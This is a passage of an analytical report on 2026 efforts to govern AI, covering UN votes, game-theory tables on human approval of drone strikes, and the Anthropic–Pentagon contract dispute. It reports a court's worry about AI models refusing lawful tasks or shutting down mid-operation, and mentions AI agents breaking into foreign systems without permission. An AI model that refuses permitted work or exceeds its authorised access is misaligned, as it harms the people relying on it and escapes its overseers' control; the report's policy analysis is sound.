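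AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, rejects the emphasis on new agreements. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argues that politicians have lost control of companies, not of a technology. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports his view that the European Union and the US government could use existing law to threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions, while a global agreement would take years. He is probably right about unauthorised access by American companies' agents, since computer-crime laws exist and can be enforced against those companies. His remedy would not work against a laboratory in a country that chose not to prosecute. Governments can enforce existing laws while they negotiate, so his argument supports acting at once more than it supports forgoing an agreement.

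### The division at the UN

The United States rejected international control of AI well before the 2026 incidents. In September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. A year later, he told the Security Council that fast progress was no reason to pause AI "or to constrain it with new global governance structures", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He wanted each government to build its own expertise and share good practice.

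In February, an American diplomat had given another reason, saying that the United States would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. This is a serious concern about a regulator, since China and Russia would have a say in any UN agency. But it is a weak objection to the scientific panel, which has two American and two Chinese members and can only publish reports.

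China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony". He called for stronger rules, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders, and said that humans must keep the final decision in military uses of AI, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026). The Russian technology site CNews reports that he wanted a consensus-based global system as soon as possible. Consensus would let China block any rule it disliked. China also stayed out of both the September statement and the Paris call, so its support for cooperation has so far required few concessions.

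On 24 November, Russia brought a draft resolution on AI to the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions. The text supported the UN panel and dialogue, called for wider access to AI for developing countries, and excluded military uses. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December. Brazil, China and India voted in favour.

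Of the 178 delegations that took part, 99 opposed the text or abstained, although Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, claimed that most had rejected Western excuses for delay. Chumakov said the Western states objected mainly to the passages on sharing technology and preventing a few companies and countries from monopolising AI. That is only his account, and some governments may have voted against Russia as the sponsor more than against the text.

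Many of the same governments had voted for the panel in February, so the committee vote does not mean that they have turned against it. But it suggests that agreement on civilian AI is not necessarily easier to reach than agreement on military AI. According to the United Nations, the Assembly passed a resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5 in December 2025. Russia was one of the five opponents of UN talks on military AI, and a year later it sponsored a text on AI that left the military out.

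### Comparison with military decisions

The civilian risks differ from military decisions in how easily states could define, check and agree on a rule. These ratings are judgements, and they apply to the most practical rule for each risk:

| Rule | Defining it | Checking it | Agreeing on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must stop models from helping to make biological weapons | Moderate: the purpose is clear, but the forbidden answers are not | Moderate: testers can question a model before release, but not control copies that people have downloaded | Easiest: no government gains if terrorists have such help |
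| Governments must report AI agents that break into foreign systems | Easy: the owner gave no permission | Moderate: victims can find an intrusion but may not know who caused it | Fairly easy for accidents, hard for a state's own operations |
| Nobody may train models above a set limit | Easy at first, but the limit needs constant revision | Moderate: large data centres are visible, while improved methods are not | Very hard: the leading countries would lose money and influence |
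| A person must approve every strike | Hard: approval can mean a click | Very hard: software can change within minutes | Hard: an army under jamming gains by breaking it |

The biological rule is easier to agree on than the military one because a state that keeps it also protects itself. An army that lets its drones fire without approval mainly endangers its enemy and nearby civilians, whereas a company that releases a dangerous model also endangers its own country. The same reasoning should in principle apply to loss of control, since no government wants a system it cannot stop. But a government that thinks the danger is small and the economic gains are large will see a limit on training as an army sees a limit on drones, as giving up an advantage for little added safety of its own.

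States also cannot separate military from civilian AI as neatly as their agreements do. When the global dialogue opened, UN Secretary-General Guterres said of civilian AI that the "same models and chips have moved into the battlefield" (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). If a training limit exempted national defence, as the Council of Europe convention does, a government could continue its largest project by moving it to the defence ministry. A military exemption may be necessary to get a civilian agreement signed, but it would remove most of the value of an agreement to limit training.

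## Why guardrails take so long, and what would speed them up

Governments are slow to accept a limit when they think it means giving up an advantage. Pessimists about international guardrails build this into a longer argument:

1. Each rival gains by using military AI first, so neither will hold back.
2. One state can block an agreement that all the others want.
3. The technology changes before diplomats finish the text.
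4. Companies build the technology, and governments do not fully control them.
5. Governments disagree on whether global rules are desirable at all.

They conclude that guardrails will either arrive too late or ban only what nobody wanted to do. Their premises vary in strength, and most are much stronger objections to some kinds of agreement than to others.

### Whether restraint can pay

At the A Coruña summit in February 2026, Dutch Defence Minister Ruben Brekelmans said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). They wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves more than their adversaries did. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they cooperated.

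Suppose armies A and B each decide whether a person must approve every drone strike. Removing that step lets the drones fire faster and keep working when their signals are jammed. In the tables below, the first number is the result's value to A and the second is its value to B. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| Restraint never pays | B keeps approval | B removes approval |
|---|---|---|
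| **A keeps approval** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A removes approval** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps its approval step, A gets 5 by removing its own and 3 by keeping it. If B removes its step, A gets 1 by removing its own and 0 by keeping it. So A removes its step whatever B does. B reasons the same way, and each gets 1 instead of 3.

Now suppose that drones without approval sometimes hit their own side's troops, and that a rival copies any advantage within weeks. Acting alone is then worth 2 instead of 5:

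| Restraint pays if the other side also restrains | B keeps approval | B removes approval |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A removes approval** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best by copying whatever B does. If p is the chance that B keeps approval, A's expected payoff is 3p from keeping it and 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, from removing it, so keeping it is better if p is above 50%.

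The two situations need different agreements. In the first, a promise is worth little unless a state that breaks it can expect to lose more than the 2 extra units it gains. In the second, each army mainly needs good reason to believe the other is holding back, so shared tests or regular meetings might be enough.

Brekelmans's description fits both tables, because in both an army gets the worst result if it holds back alone. The tables differ in what an army would do if it were confident that its rival was holding back. How long a lead lasts in a real war could offer some evidence. If enemies copy each new drone within weeks, a value of 5 for acting alone is too high. Armies that keep human approval when no rule requires it probably find it useful. One could also ask a government whether it would accept a rule if its rival did too, with checks that the government had designed itself. If it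 refused, the first table would fit better.

The answer probably differs between uses. The first table seems realistic for drones under heavy jamming. Neither table fits a rule to keep one nuclear warning channel independent of AI, because a state benefits from following that rule even if its rival doesn't follow it.

Even in the first table, an army can do better by keeping approval if both armies face the same choice every year. An army that removes approval gains 2 units in the first year, but if its rival then does the same, it gets 1 unit instead of 3 in every later year. These later losses discourage removal only if the rival would notice and the first year would not decide a war. The first premise is therefore strong for weapons that are hard to observe or could win a war quickly, but too broad for military AI in general.

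### Blocking an agreement without a veto

The second premise is accurate for the Conventional Weapons Convention. Reuters reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules at the November 2026 conference, but Russia's opposition weakened the outcome. But the General Assembly decides by majority, so UN exchanges on military AI took place in June 2026 even though Russia and the United States had voted against holding them.

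But the exchanges were very modest. In *The UN's (In)formal Exchanges on Military AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Cheyenne Ong, an analyst at Singapore's defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, describes how delegations drafted the resolution. Some delegations wanted confirmation that the talks would not prejudge their future positions, and one asked that the talks have no official status. Someone suggested a series of webinars. The Netherlands and South Korea, which sponsored the resolution, settled on the word "exchanges" because it was vague enough for most delegations. The only required result was a factual summary.

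Several delegations then told the major powers that it was reasonable to support such a modest proposal. Russia and the United States still voted no, so the sponsors gained nothing by weakening the text. Powerful states can evidently weaken a text without a veto because other governments want them to take part. Before weakening a text again, sponsors could ask the objecting government whether the change would win its vote.

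### Six doublings in two years

The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to write its instrument on autonomous weapons. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the software tasks that models can complete, based on how long each task would take a skilled person. In 2026, both Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported that this length was doubling about every four months.

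At that pace, the length doubles six times in two years (24 ÷ 4), growing by a factor of 2⁶, or 64. If the best model could complete a one-hour task when the group started, the best model when the group finished could complete a 64-hour task, equal to eight working days.

This measures software work, not military power. A model that can complete programming tasks 64 times longer does not give a drone a larger battery or an army more shells. The pace could also change. If the doubling time were seven months, close to METR's average for 2019 to 2025, the factor would be about 11 instead of 64.

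Militaries also take time to adopt new systems. The US Department of Defense vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support secret projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Diplomats therefore have more time than the factor of 64 suggests, although a supplier that already has clearance can offer newer models much sooner.

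The third premise is weaker still if negotiators choose rules that still apply as technology changes. A rule about technical features, such as the sensor a drone must carry or the amount of computing a developer may use, can become obsolete when engineers build a different tool. Rules about responsibility last longer because they describe what people must do. For example, a requirement that a named officer be able to explain why each target is lawful applies equally to an old bomb and to next year's software. States wrote Additional Protocol I's duties of precaution in 1977, before modern armed drones existed, and those duties cover drones without amendment.

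Rules about responsibility can still become ineffective if software proposes more targets than the responsible officer can check. A limit on targets per reviewer would stay effective longer, because people's reading speed hardly changes.

Negotiators can also tie a duty to an event instead of a date. Anthropic does not update a model that the military has already installed. It trains a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. A duty to repeat legal reviews after significant changes would apply to each replacement without anyone having to amend the treaty.

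### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The fourth premise is about who controls the technology. In 2026 an AI company and the world's largest military budget fought over exactly that.

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In autumn 2025, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. By January 2026, its terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.

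On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. He said that if the company refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The court later pointed out that the first threat implied that the company was a danger to national security, while the second implied that it was essential.

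Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with the company. The formal designation followed in March. The military kept using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran because the model was deeply embedded in its systems, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

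Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it, but added that the department was free to choose another supplier. The law in that case concerns sabotage by an "adversary". On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under a second law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this second law covers "any person".

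Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and allowed by contract. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the definition of a supply chain risk depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

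Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicted that the court would probably grant it, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

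For now, the department may exclude Claude from its own work, but Judge Lin's ruling blocks the wider penalties. In September, the department expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### Contracts as a guardrail

The Pentagon's side has a serious argument that an important supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses, which Thayer (2026) makes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the appeals court worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department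 would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. If he understood them correctly, that would not work during an attack that lasts minutes.

Another objection is that it is undemocratic for a company's executives to decide how an elected government fights. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but he held that Anthropic did not have to supply a product for a use it considered unsafe. The two views are compatible if the department buys its AI elsewhere, which Judge Lin said it was free to do.

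That freedom is the main weakness of a contract as a guardrail. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. A limit in one company's contract therefore restrains an army only until it can switch suppliers, and the Pentagon expected to finish switching suppliers for its classified work in about seven months.

Anthropic also had no way to check compliance, so it might never have found out if an officer had used Claude to direct autonomous drones. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the company's limits on military use "purely contractual". Anthropic could not see what military users typed, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. A safeguard in the military version gave each request a risk score, but the company could not read the scores.

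A company can make a limit harder to evade by training its model to refuse certain tasks. But the appeals court cited restrictions built into Claude as support for excluding Anthropic. Under that ruling, a supplier may lose the customer if it builds a limit into the model, but it cannot enforce the limit otherwise.

Outsiders know little about the terms in other contracts, so a foreign government could hardly rely on any limits they contain. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that The Intercept, an American news organisation, had to sue to obtain records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

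The dispute weakens the fourth premise as much as it supports it. Anthropic had the technology but could not impose its limits on a customer willing to leave. Since governments decide how their armies use AI, they can also make promises to one another about that use. Private development is a serious obstacle to limits on training, because companies would have to change what they build, but only a minor obstacle to a rule that a person must approve every strike.

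### Opposition to global rules

The fifth premise is well supported. According to Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the United States voted against the resolution on UN exchanges in November 2025, saying the text risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over AI. The resolution provided for three days of talks. The United States evidently objected to where such talks might lead, so a milder text would probably not have resolved its objection. Klare links this position to President Trump's aim of winning a race for "global dominance in artificial intelligence".

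Yet the same administration agreed to set up an incident channel with China, and Trump told Xi that humans should be involved in AI's military decisions. It has opposed global institutions more consistently than it has opposed limits. The fifth premise is therefore a strong reason to doubt that the UN will soon create a regulator for military AI, but a weaker reason to doubt that two or three governments could reach an agreement.

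In *AI in the Military Domain*, Vestner and Cleobury (2026) think the June exchanges could grow into a single permanent forum. They expect this to be difficult because many separate initiatives already exist and the great powers are reluctant to make norms together. A single forum would help smaller states, which have few diplomats to send to several talks, but it would not by itself change the American position. Abolishing the consensus rule would not change that position either, because a state that cannot block a treaty can still refuse to join it.

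### Five ways to save time

Each of the main remedies for delay makes an agreement faster by covering less or including fewer states:

| Remedy | Time it could save | Reach it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow first rule | Years: the 1963 hotline took about one year from proposal to agreement | All the uses that the rule leaves out |
| A treaty outside the consensus forum | Years: states signed the mine ban 14 months after Canada's invitation | Probably Russia, the United States and Israel |
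| A framework with amendable annexes | Little at first, but later updates could take months instead of years | States that opt out of an update |
| Agreement among a few powers | Years, if leaders settle it themselves | All other armies, including those of countries that make and export drones |
| Purchasing rules | The most, since a minister can issue them in a day | Foreign armies, and software that an army writes itself |

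**A narrow first rule** should cover a situation like the one in the second payoff table, where each side will hold back if it expects the other to. A minimum distance between uncrewed ships is a good candidate, because both navies want to avoid collisions. A rule that requires no military to change anything would be quick to agree but too narrow to be useful. States might also present a small rule as a complete solution, so the text should include a date for talks on the next subject.

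Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials now want states to be prepared to consider **a treaty outside the consensus forum**. The states writing it could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote, as states did for the mine ban. But they would have to give up on persuading the main opponents for some years.

**Amendable annexes** would separate the parts of an agreement that go out of date quickly from those that last. The main treaty would contain the duties of commanders and governments, and an annex would contain technical standards for testing. Suppose members voted on the annex once a year, and each change bound every member that did not object within six months. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four months, it would grow by a factor of 8 between votes, instead of 64 during a two-year negotiation. Few armies would accept such a system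 without the right to object, but that right would let the army that gains most from an outdated standard keep using it.

**Agreement among a few powers** could begin at a major defence conference instead of a summit. Ong suggests that talks on military AI might be more likely to succeed there than at the UN, where the tradition is to restrict weapons. Like-minded countries could also set their own pace. Countries at the Shangri-La Dialogue, a yearly defence conference in Singapore, discussed threats to undersea infrastructure in 2025 and launched an initiative on guiding principles for protecting it a year later. Defence officials could similarly start with methods for testing AI. However, like-minded countries are rarely each other's main threat, and they would save time partly by leaving out the rivals they most need to agree with.

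**Purchasing rules** are the fastest remedy because a government can impose them on its own suppliers. Hegseth changed the terms of the department's AI contracts with one memorandum. A future minister could use another to require a separate approval step in every armed drone, sealed logs of each decision, and new tests whenever a supplier replaces a model. Such terms can also cover subcontractors. According to Mondaq, the department asked contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products. It could also ask them to certify that their drones include the approval step.

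The next minister could cancel these rules just as quickly, and a rival could not verify them by reading the contracts. But they would still make a treaty easier to reach. An army that had already bought drones with a sealed approval step and trained its crews to use them would have little to change if a treaty required that step. Allies that buy from the same manufacturers could adopt the same terms, so negotiators could copy a standard already in use rather than argue over wording.
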